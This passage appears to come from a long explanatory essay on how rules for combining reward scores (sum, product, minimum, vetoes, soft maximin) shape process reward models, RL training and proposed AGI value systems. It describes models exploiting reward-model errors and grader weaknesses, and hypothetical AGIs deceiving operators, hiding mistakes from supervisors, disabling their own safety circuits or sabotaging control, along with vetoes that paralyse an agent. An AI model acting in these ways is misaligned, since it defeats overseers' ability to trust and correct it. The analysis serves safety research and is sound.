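Zhang and colleagues argue that the last score suits PRMs trained on continuations, while the product or minimum suits those trained on human or model judgements. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* had reported a similar pattern. Zhang and colleagues' detailed results are less consistent. This table shows the average accuracy over seven sets of problems when PRMs chose among eight solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model. Choosing the most common answer instead gave 66.2 percent.

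| PRM | Labels | Last | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | continuations | 64.1 | 64.2 | 64.5 |
| RLHFlow, Mistral data | continuations | 63.9 | 64.2 | 63.4 |
| RLHFlow, DeepSeek data | continuations | 63.1 | 64.9 | 63.5 |
| Qwen, Math-Shepherd data | continuations | 65.4 | 64.3 | 64.9 |
| Qwen, Lightman data | human | 64.7 | 64.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | continuations and model judgement | 66.1 | 67.6 | 67.1 |

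The last score is best for only one of the four PRMs trained on continuations. Without one set of problems, general science questions from a test called MMLU, it is best for three, as the theory predicts. But when a larger model writes the solutions, the last score is best for none of them on average over all seven sets.

The rules may also give similar results because the lowest score is often the last. In several of the PRMs that Zhang and colleagues examined, the final step had the lowest score in more than 40 percent of solutions. In those solutions, the minimum and the last score are identical, even if the PRM's scores don't mean what its designers intended.

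Newer work doesn't settle the question. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compared the last score with the product for three language models, also choosing among eight solutions. The last score and the product gave average accuracies of 40.7 and 40.6 percent for the first model, 24.7 and 23.7 percent for the second, and 42.1 percent each for the third. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) follows earlier practice, using the product for PRMs that classify steps as correct or incorrect and the minimum for those with real-valued scores. This avoids multiplying scores that may be negative, but a comparison between the two kinds of PRM then tests the rules as well as the models.

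#### Choosing the next step

A step that is very likely to be correct may still not be useful. Repeating the question, for example, is correct but may bring the solution no closer. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest using forecasts of success to guide searches that choose one step at a time. When their larger process reward model (PRM) chose the best of eight candidates at every step, average accuracy was 66.6 percent, compared with 66.5 percent when an outcome reward model chose among eight complete solutions.

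### Training a language model on step scores

Developers can also use step scores as rewards for training the language model that writes the solutions. Standard reinforcement learning adds up these scores. If they measure correctness, the model can increase its total reward by writing more correct lines, even when those lines don't help solve the problem.

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a nine-step solution. The first three steps contain only discussion of how to approach the problem, and the remaining six are an attempt to solve it. The table shows four of the steps. Its last column uses a weighted sum that gives more weight to low scores.

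| Step | PRM score | Sum of scores from this step on | Sum weighted towards low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (discussion) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 3 (discussion) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 5 (first error) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 7 (lowest score) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |

Training with the ordinary sum makes the discussion steps more likely, even though the solution is wrong, and the attempts to solve the problem less likely. The model can end up discussing problems without solving them. The weighted version makes all the steps less likely, with the largest reduction at the first error.

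Cheng and colleagues designed this version to approximate the minimum. If step w has the lowest score, the exact rule assigns

$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\ldots,r_n)&\text{if }t\le w\\0&\text{if }t>w\end{cases}$$

All steps up to the worst one get its score, and the later steps get 0. To implement this with ordinary training software, they multiply each score by a weight before adding:

$$r_i^*=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\,r_i$$

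As the temperature T approaches 0, the lowest score gets all the weight. The table uses a temperature of 1, but the main experiments used 0.1. The software still adds numbers, but the total approximates the lowest score and no longer grows with the number of steps.

In their experiments with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, training with the ordinary sum collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, average accuracy on five sets of problems had fallen from 39.5 percent before training to about 30 percent. With the approximate minimum, the best version reached 49.3 percent. Training that rewarded only correct final answers reached 48.3 percent but needed about three times as many updates to reach the same accuracy on one of the sets. With the minimum, the model still exploited errors in the PRM, but it did so later than with the sum.

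Adding known answers for a tenth of the problems raised this model's average accuracy from 49.3 to 53.3 percent. Almost all of the gain came from one of the five sets, where accuracy rose from 60 to 82.5 percent. The average of the other four rose only from 45.4 to 46.0 percent. Two other models also improved, by 2 and 3 percentage points on average.

The experiment is good evidence against adding correctness scores. It is weaker evidence that taking the minimum is better than multiplying, because the main comparison was between the minimum and the ordinary sum. Training could also add the logarithms of the probabilities, which gives the logarithm of their product. These logarithms are never positive, so an extra step could not raise the total.

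### Agents that use tools

AI agents carry out long tasks with search engines, files and other software. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) argues that a reward given only at the end of such a task often provides too little information to guide the steps before it. An agent can correct some of its mistakes, so rules for combining step scores that suit a mathematical proof may not suit an agent's task.

Suppose an agent searches for trains on the wrong date, notices the mistake and books the right train. Its four steps score 0.95, 0.1, 0.95 and 0.95. Another agent's four steps all score 0.6. The product is 0.09 for the first agent and 0.13 for the second, and the minimum is 0.1 and 0.6, so both rules rank the second agent higher. Using only the last score ranks the first agent higher. That ranking is sensible if the mistake no longer matters. But an agent that deleted an important file along the way could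 also have a high last score, unless the score takes that damage into account.

*AgentProcessBench* (2026) labels each step +1 if it is effective, 0 if it is neutral or exploratory, and −1 if it is incorrect or harmful. Because of the 0 label, an unsuccessful search need not count as an error. The instructions also contain a "cumulative penalty" rule for steps that follow a mistake. If every later step that builds on the mistake gets −1, early mistakes lower the sum of the labels much more than late ones. In a six-step task where the steps before the mistake are effective and the steps after it build on it, a mistake in the second step would give 1 − 5 = −4, and a mistake in the last step would give 5 − 1 = 4.

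The scores in recent systems also differ in what they measure. *SCI-PRM* (2026), for scientific reasoning with tools, scores the current step given everything before it and is trained on labels of 0 or 1. According to *Choosing Before Acting* (2026), the AgentPRM method models both "promise" and "progress". These resemble the forecast of success and the change in that forecast, which have to be combined across steps by different rules. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), on agents that analyse data, describes the sum and the mean as the typical ways of combining step rewards. A sum of correctness scores would have the problem that Cheng and colleagues found, and one disastrous step among many good ones could barely lower a mean.

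An agent may not need to combine scores during training. *PRO-CUA* (2026) trains agents that operate computers by scoring each proposed action as acceptable or not. Its process reward model (PRM) judges the action from the task and the earlier actions, so an action can be acceptable even if it differs from an expert's. The paper argues that training tolerates errors in these scores better than best-of-N, which picks the highest-scoring of several proposed actions. Training averages over many actions and situations, while in best-of-N a single wrong score can determine what the agent does next.

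Other systems evaluate the sequence as a whole. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) scores a programming agent's completed work against several criteria:

$$s(\tau)=\sum_k w_k\,q_k(\tau)$$

Here τ is the entire sequence of actions, q_k measures how well the sequence meets criterion k, and w_k is the weight of that criterion. The sum is over criteria instead of steps, so the evaluator can recognise that a later edit repaired an earlier one. But adding the scores is still appropriate only if good performance on one criterion can compensate for poor performance on another.

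To evaluate agents that use graphical interfaces, *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) divides their actions into groups, each with its own subgoal. A model first judges whether each action was correct and advanced the subgoal. A second evaluation then scores the group from these written judgements, because the action scores alone leave out how the actions fit together. After scoring all the groups in order, the system revises each group's score in light of the whole task. A search that looked useless at first can therefore gain credit if a later group depended on what it found.

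## How the combining rule changes what an agent does

Suppose an AI assistant could finish an urgent job by deceiving its operator. It values deception at −10, but the plan also has five benefits worth 3 each. If the assistant adds these values, the plan is worth 5, so it deceives the operator. If it takes the minimum, the plan is worth −10, however many benefits it has.

Byrnes considered the minimum as a design for AGI mainly for this reason. He was somewhat hopeful that designers could give an AGI an immediate negative reaction to the thought of deceiving its operator, but the AGI would also have many other motives. In a comment on *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs*, he wrote that making sure those motives never outweigh the negative reaction seems harder than giving every such reaction a veto.

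### From the minimum to the maximum

If a human assistant felt torn about what to do next, Byrnes would want them to do only things that seem clearly good in all respects or, better still, to stop and ask. An AGI's designers could choose a combining rule that produces similar behaviour, whatever rule the human brain uses.

He described a continuous range of rules but gave no formula for the points between the minimum, the average and the maximum. One candidate is the formula that van Niekerk and colleagues used for tasks with alternative goals, if the parts have equal weights and the temperature can also be negative. For the café (+4), the friend (+3) and the rain (−5), it gives these values:

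| Temperature | Value of the outing |
|---|---|
| just below 0 (minimum) | −5 |
| −1 | −3.90 |
| −10 | −0.20 |
| very large, positive or negative (average) | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 3.21 |
| just above 0 (maximum) | 4 |

Even a small shift from the average towards the minimum makes the outing worse than doing nothing.

Vetoing every plan that has a part with a negative value rules out the same plans as using the minimum, but the two rules can rank the remaining plans differently. Suppose one plan has parts worth 1 and 20, and another has two parts worth 2 each. An agent that uses the minimum would choose the second plan, while one that applies the veto and then adds the values would choose the first.

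### Good plans that a veto rejects

A veto is sensitive to errors in the stored values. Suppose a plan has 20 acceptable parts, each with a 5 percent chance of having a stored value that is wrongly negative. If these errors are independent, all 20 parts pass only 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰), so the veto blocks 64 percent of such plans. To block only 5 percent, the error rate per part would have to fall to about 0.26 percent.

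The agent could instead reject a plan only if at least two parts have negative values. The next table also includes harmful plans, in which one of the 20 parts is bad and the agent recognises it 90 percent of the time.

| Negative parts needed for a veto | Share of good plans it blocks | Share of harmful plans it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 96% |
| 2 | 26% | 58% |

One of Byrnes's doubts was about where to set the veto threshold. If it is too low, the AGI can't do anything, and if it is too high, the veto misses important problems.

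False alarms do less damage when the agent has other plans to consider. If it has ten good plans with independent errors, the veto has only about a 1 percent chance of blocking them all. But plans for the same task often share parts. If all ten involve sending an email and the agent wrongly gives that step a negative value, it will reject every plan. The veto also favours short plans, since it would block only 23 percent of good plans with five parts.

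#### Doing nothing

For cases where the agent rejects every plan, Byrnes suggested making "do nothing" automatically acceptable. One commenter thought a better fallback might be to keep options open while gathering information and talking to others, and pointed out that doing nothing is sometimes clearly worse. Byrnes replied that he was mainly thinking of the period before designers trust the AGI. He agreed that freezing forever is a bad strategy for people and would eventually be a bad one for AGIs.

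Another commenter noted that every action might have a remote chance of a bad outcome, in which case a strict rule would stop the agent from doing anything. They suggested giving losses extra weight instead of forbidding them.

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes a situation where waiting could be harmful. A parrot gets loose in an automated factory, and the AI system that runs it has never had to weigh animal safety, human safety, product damage and production against one another. The system can try to reach a responsible human or, failing that, shut the factory down safely. But if the parrot flies straight into the production line, there is no time for a safe shutdown, and an agent that always treats inaction as acceptable would let the machines run.

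### Detecting conflict

Byrnes also proposed a circuit that detects when a plan combines a part with a very high value and a part with a very negative one. This test is narrower than a veto. If "very" means above +3 or below −3, the circuit flags going to the café in the rain (+4 for the café, −5 for the rain). It doesn't flag a walk alone in the rain, because no part of that plan has a very high value.

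In his example, an AGI with the values and habits of a helpful person thinks of filling the universe with hedonium, a hypothetical kind of matter that produces as much pleasure as possible. Some of its values would presumably count strongly for this idea and others strongly against it. The designers could then pause the AGI, suppress each side of the conflict in turn, and look at the thought that results each time. They would choose the thought they prefer and record their choice as a large change to the stored values.

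Such a correction could affect other plans. Suppose the designers approve of going to the café in the rain and raise the rain's value from −5 to 0. The agent would then no longer avoid rain on any outing. The designers could instead store their approval for this particular combination, but it would apply only to that combination.

The circuit also needs the two values to stay far apart. If the parts' values converged, as in Byrnes's consensus hypothesis, +4 and −5 would both move towards −0.5, and the circuit would have no gap to detect. Byrnes thought his proposals should still work in that case but wasn't certain.

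He suggested a second circuit for confusion, meaning two models with good records making opposite predictions. He was less sure how to respond to it, because it could signal either a dangerous change in how the AGI understands the world or a small misunderstanding about proteins. One option was to pause the AGI only if the confusion concerned something critical to safety, such as its supervisor's corrections or its own programming.

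Byrnes also worried that the circuits might not match what people mean by conflict and confusion, and that an AGI that knew about the circuits might try to disable them. He imagined keeping the AGI's value for "the idea of having this mechanism" positive, but he didn't know how.

### Redescribing a plan

All these designs start from a list of parts, and a plan can be divided into parts in more than one way, as with the café outing. In the introduction to his *Valence series*, Byrnes considers a person with mixed feelings about going to the gym and concludes that each thought has a definite value but the action does not.

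Suppose keeping the resolution is worth 5, and the noise, the cold and the smell are worth −1 each.

| Parts in the description | Sum | Average | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| resolution (5), noise (−1), cold (−1), smell (−1) | 2 | 0.5 | −1 | 5 |
| resolution (5), discomfort (−3) | 2 | 1 | −3 | 5 |
| promise (2.5), fitness (2.5), discomfort (−3) | 2 | 0.67 | −3 | 2.5 |
| resolution (5) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

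The first three descriptions cover the same things, and again only the sum is the same for all three. The last description leaves out the discomfort, and no combining rule can correct for that.

A veto with a threshold can fail when a part is split into smaller ones. An agent that rejects any plan with a part below −2 would reject the gym if the discomfort is one part, but accept it if the noise, the cold and the smell are separate parts. It could also accept a harm worth −10 if the harm is split into ten steps worth −1 each. Merging parts can have the same effect. If the assistant treats "deceive the operator to finish the job" as a single concept worth 5, the lowest value in the plan is 5 and the veto doesn't apply.

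This is a particular problem for an agent that discards thoughts with negative values and looks for new ones, as Byrnes thinks the brain does. Someone put off by the noise may go on to think of the resolution, and then get up and go. In a similar example from *Valence & Normativity*, a person who dislikes the thought of an enemy winning a war can keep planning by thinking about the enemy's defeat instead.

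Even if the brain valued each thought at the value of its worst part, a person could describe a plan in several ways and act on the first description with no bad part. If each description independently has an 80 percent chance of including something bad, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one of ten descriptions includes nothing bad. Designers could require a plan to pass under several descriptions, but each one would add parts that might wrongly have negative values.

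### Choosing the best of many plans

As with the missing treatment combinations, an agent that picks the plan with the highest estimate tends to overrate its choice, and the error grows as it considers more plans. Suppose it compares 1,000 equally good plans with nine parts each, and its value for each part has a random error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If all the errors are independent, the sum of the nine errors in a plan has a standard deviation of √9 = 3. The highest of 1,000 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so an agent that adds the values of the parts overrates the plan it chooses by about 3 × 3.24 = 9.7 on average.

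The next table compares the rules when every part is really worth 0, so that the true value of every plan is also 0.

| Rule | Average estimate for any one plan | Average estimate for the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 9.7 |
| Average | 0 | 1.1 |
| Minimum | −1.5 | 0.15 |
| Maximum | 1.5 | 3.8 |

The sum has a larger scale than the other rules, so it is fairer to compare the minimum and the maximum with the average. The minimum underrates a typical plan because it uses the lowest of nine estimates, and this almost cancels the overrating that comes from choosing the best-looking plan. The maximum uses the highest estimate in each plan, and the agent then picks the plan whose highest estimate is largest.

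#### Plans that share parts

These figures assume that one plan's error is independent of another's, which is unlikely if plans share parts. If all 1,000 plans share seven parts and differ only in the other two, the errors in the shared parts don't affect the choice. Choosing the best-looking plan then adds only √2 × 3.24 = 4.6 to the overrating when the parts' values are summed.

A complete search can still do badly with few stored values. Suppose each of a plan's nine parts comes from a slot with ten equally good options, which gives 90 stored values and a billion possible plans. An agent that adds the stored values will pick the most overrated option in every slot. The highest of ten errors is 1.54 on average, so the agent overrates its plan by nearly 14. If each of the billion plans had its own independent error instead, the agent would overrate its plan by about 18.

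#### New ideas from old pieces

An agent can overrate a new plan even if it knows the exact value of every part, because adding those values leaves out the effects of interactions between the parts. If these effects are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 and are independent between plans, the agent overrates the best-looking of 1,000 equally good plans by 9.7 on average.

Byrnes gives a similar warning about AGI. If the value function bases the value of a new idea on the values of its familiar pieces, the result may not be what the designers would have wanted. One of his examples is the idea of overthrowing the US government with mind-control beams. A conflict detector would help only if one of those pieces already had a strongly negative value.

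Search is still useful when some plans really are better than others. Suppose the plans' true values also follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3, independently of the errors. The best-looking of 1,000 plans then has an estimate about 13.8 above the average, and on average half of this advantage is real. The agent therefore gains about 6.9 over a typical plan. But it would wrongly prefer the new plan to a familiar plan that it knows is 8 above average. It could avoid this mistake by halving the estimated advantage of every new plan.

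#### Searching past a veto

A reliable veto can also fail when most of the plans are harmful. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 plans with 20 parts each. Ten are good, and the other 990 each have one harmful part, which the agent overlooks 1 percent of the time. Each harmless part again has a 5 percent chance of being wrongly assigned a negative value. On average, 3.6 good plans and 3.7 harmful ones pass the veto. About half of the remaining plans are therefore harmful, even though the agent recognises 99 percent of harmful parts.

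### Inspecting and changing separate rewards

A high total value gives designers little information about why an agent likes a plan. As Byrnes points out in *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*, an AGI might highly value a thought about its own thinking either because it is planning to sabotage its control systems or because it has found a harmless improvement. With a separate value for each reward component, designers might see that a plan worth 8 gets 7 from following yesterday's command and 1 from learning something new.

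They would still not see how the agent intends to earn these rewards. Hiding a mistake from a supervisor could have the same predicted approval as doing the job well.

Byrnes's other reason for separate values was that they change at different speeds. He imagined an alien who removes a person's desire for admiration. The person's jokes still make their friends laugh, but this no longer feels good, so the person gradually stops joking and may later stop seeing these friends. They take even longer to give up watching football, which they had followed only to fit in, perhaps without realising it.

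Temporal-difference learning can have a similar delay. Suppose an agent gets a reward after 20 steps, and the designers then remove the reward. If the agent updates each value as it leaves a state and corrects the whole error each time, it needs 20 episodes to lower the first state's value to 0. If it kept a separate value for each reward, the designers could set the weight of that reward to 0 and change all the totals immediately. Byrnes compared this to a car, whose wheels have to respond as soon as the driver turns the steering wheel.

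#### Why habits lag behind

Habits would change more slowly. In Byrnes's design, the policy uses the total prediction error to learn which thoughts and actions to bring up. It doesn't record which reward strengthened which habit, so changing a weight doesn't affect the policy until the agent has new experiences. The former football fan would still think of watching the match and might sometimes turn on the television out of habit, but would find the idea unappealing as soon as they considered it.

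Byrnes thought this was probably safe enough, because AGIs are mainly dangerous when they think of clever new plans, and they would almost certainly have to evaluate those. He estimated that separate values would add a few percent to the computation required, whereas separate policies would multiply it. His argument doesn't cover a harmful habit that the agent carries out without evaluating it. The new totals can also mislead, as in the corridor example, because they measure what the agent's old behaviour would bring.

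One commenter objected that an agent that plans with a model of the world would change its behaviour immediately. Psychologists test for this by changing the reward at the end of a maze. A mouse that plans can switch routes quickly, while one that relies on stored values has to reach the end several times first. Byrnes didn't entirely agree with the objection, because he thinks "model-based" and "model-free" each cover many different methods.

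#### How many components

More components could make an agent easier to inspect but harder to predict. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert note in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* that the number of ways objectives can combine grows exponentially with the number of objectives. They also warn that an agent with strongly conflicting objectives might have an incentive to change or remove some of them. Byrnes commented that he would like thousands of components, perhaps one for every word in the dictionary.

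### Softer versions of the minimum

A rule between the sum and the minimum might avoid large losses without paralysing the agent. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, tested several such rules. Each one transforms the agent's values for separate objectives and then adds the results. Their most successful rule, split-function exp-log loss aversion (SFELLA), uses

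$$f(x)=\begin{cases}\ln(x+1)&\text{if }x>0\\1-e^{-x}&\text{if }x\le 0\end{cases}$$

A gain of 10 becomes 2.40, a loss of 1 becomes −1.72 and a loss of 2 becomes −6.39. The agent would therefore accept a loss of 1 in return for a gain of 10, but not a loss of 2.

Exponential loss aversion (ELA) applies the second line of the formula to gains as well, and linear-exponential loss aversion (LELA) adds x to the result. Squared error based alignment (SEBA) leaves performance unchanged and replaces a loss in alignment, such as damage to the surroundings, with minus its square. The table shows how much performance an agent would have to gain to offset a loss in alignment.

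| Rule | Gain needed for a loss of 1 | Gain needed for a loss of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 2 |
| SEBA | 1 | 4 |
| LELA | 1.9 | 7.4 |
| SFELLA | 4.6 | 594 |
| ELA | no gain is enough | no gain is enough |
| Minimum | no gain is enough | no gain is enough |

Under these rules, an agent's decision can depend on the units of reward. If the designers multiply both rewards by 10, a gain of 10 and a loss of 1 become 100 and 10. SFELLA then turns them into 4.6 and about −22,000, so the agent refuses a trade it accepted before. Adding the rewards directly would give the same decision in both cases. Smith and colleagues designed their functions for values mostly between −3 and 3, but the rewards in their experiments varied much more.

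#### Results in four small worlds

The rules were tested in four grid worlds with separate rewards for performance and alignment. In two of the worlds, an agent delivers bottles and may drop one when carrying two. It can pick up a dropped bottle in one world, but the bottle breaks in the other. In Sokoban, the quickest route to the goal requires pushing a box irreversibly into a corner. In Doors, the agent can take 6 steps and leave doors open, 8 steps and close them, or 10 steps and go around.

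The table shows average scores over 5,000 episodes of learning with the original rewards. The last column shows scores for an older method that first aims for a set level of alignment and then maximises performance.

| World | ELA | LELA | SEBA | SFELLA | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 4.61 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 5.57 | 2.55 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 18.07 | 29.55 | 28.94 | 27.44 | 26.40 |
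| Sokoban | 10.55 | −14.97 | −15.35 | 11.06 | 10.91 |
| Doors | 3.20 | 8.63 | −0.56 | 4.31 | 4.51 |

SFELLA did well in all four worlds, though it wasn't always the best. After training, all the methods performed about equally well, so the differences between them mainly reflect mistakes made during learning.

SFELLA also performed well when the researchers multiplied the performance reward by 100. With breakable bottles, it scored 5.38, compared with 2.04 for the threshold method and −16.27 for ELA. But when they multiplied the alignment reward by 100 instead, SFELLA fell to −4.33 and the threshold method to −0.21. The experiments had only two objectives and didn't include a plain sum or a strict minimum, so they don't show how much a soft veto improves on adding.

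#### When to ask for help

Smith and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask a human mentor when its rule rejects a plan that a sum would accept and the agent has no other usable plan. For example, an agent whose only option is the rainy café outing would ask, because the outing's sum is 2 but SFELLA gives it about −144 due to the rain. If both rules reject a plan, as with a walk alone in the rain, the agent doesn't need to ask. Unlike Byrnes's detector, this test lets the agent resolve a conflict by itself if both rules agree.

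Designers also have to decide when to transform the values. In the discussion of *A brief review*, a member of the team explained that transforming the reward at every step, rather than the total for each objective, makes an agent more averse to risk but slows learning. Suppose one objective brings −2 now and +2 later, without discounting. The total is 0, which SFELLA leaves at 0. If the agent instead transforms each reward before adding them, it gets −6.39 + 1.10 = −5.29 and may refuse the plan, even though the later gain would fully make up for the early loss.

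### The dispute over a single reward

In 2021, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued in *Reward is enough* that maximising a single reward could account for intelligence and lead to AGI. According to Vamplew and colleagues, the four researchers accepted that agents can have several objectives but held that a single number can represent weighted combinations of them.

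Vamplew and colleagues reply that an agent using a weighted sum can't select every good compromise. Suppose one plan brings 10 units of food and no company, another brings 10 of company and no food, and a third brings 4 of each. If the weights are positive and add up to 1, the better of the first two plans is always worth at least 5 and the third is always worth 4, so the agent never takes the third. It would take the third if it valued each plan by the smaller of its two amounts.

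This argument counts against weighted sums, but a single reward can be calculated in other ways. For example, a designer could reward the agent at the end with the smaller of its two totals. Byrnes raised this point with Smith and colleagues, asking whether their method was just reinforcement learning with a more complicated objective. They answered that they combine the values when the agent chooses an action, not when it receives a reward.

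Ranking plans by safety and using pleasure only to break ties is harder to reduce to one number. If safety and pleasure vary continuously, no single number can represent this ranking. But if both are whole numbers from 0 to 9, the score 10 × safety + pleasure ranks all guaranteed outcomes correctly.

The case for separate rewards is stronger when priorities change. An agent that has seen only a total can't tell how to behave if one component starts to matter more. Vamplew and colleagues propose that an agent learn good policies for many possible priorities and then select one. An overseer would review the results and could change the priorities, often without retraining the agent. The researchers acknowledge that a superhuman AGI might deceive its overseer or reason in ways too complex for people to follow.

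Vamplew and colleagues also consider a single objective dangerous. Silver and colleagues imagined an agent that gets a reward for every round pebble it collects and learns to use tools, persuade people and even build a company. Vamplew and colleagues compare this agent to the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that enslaves humanity and uses up all resources to make paperclips. Separate safety rewards could prevent such behaviour only if they covered the relevant harms and the combining rule gave them enough influence.

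### Rubrics with vetoes

Developers face the same choice between adding and vetoing when they train language models with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer. In 2025, Zenan Huang and colleagues described a rubric system in which failing a critical criterion can cancel the reward for all the others. One use is to stop a model from earning a high score by exploiting weaknesses in the grading.

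Suppose an answer meets nine of ten equally weighted criteria but cites an invented source. A sum gives it 9 out of 10, whereas a veto for invented sources gives it 0. Under the veto, better style or more detail can't raise the score of an answer that cites an invented source.

Developers have to use veto criteria sparingly. If a grader wrongly fails a good answer on each criterion 5 percent of the time, and these errors are independent, two veto criteria would reject about 10 percent of good answers and twenty would reject about 64 percent.

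Vetoes can also leave a model with nothing to learn from. Some training methods generate several answers to a question and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If each answer independently has a 90 percent chance of being vetoed and scoring 0, every answer will score 0 in 43 percent of groups of eight. The model can't learn from those groups which answer was closest to acceptable. Replacing the veto with a large penalty would preserve the differences between answers' scores, but enough points on other criteria could then outweigh the penalty.
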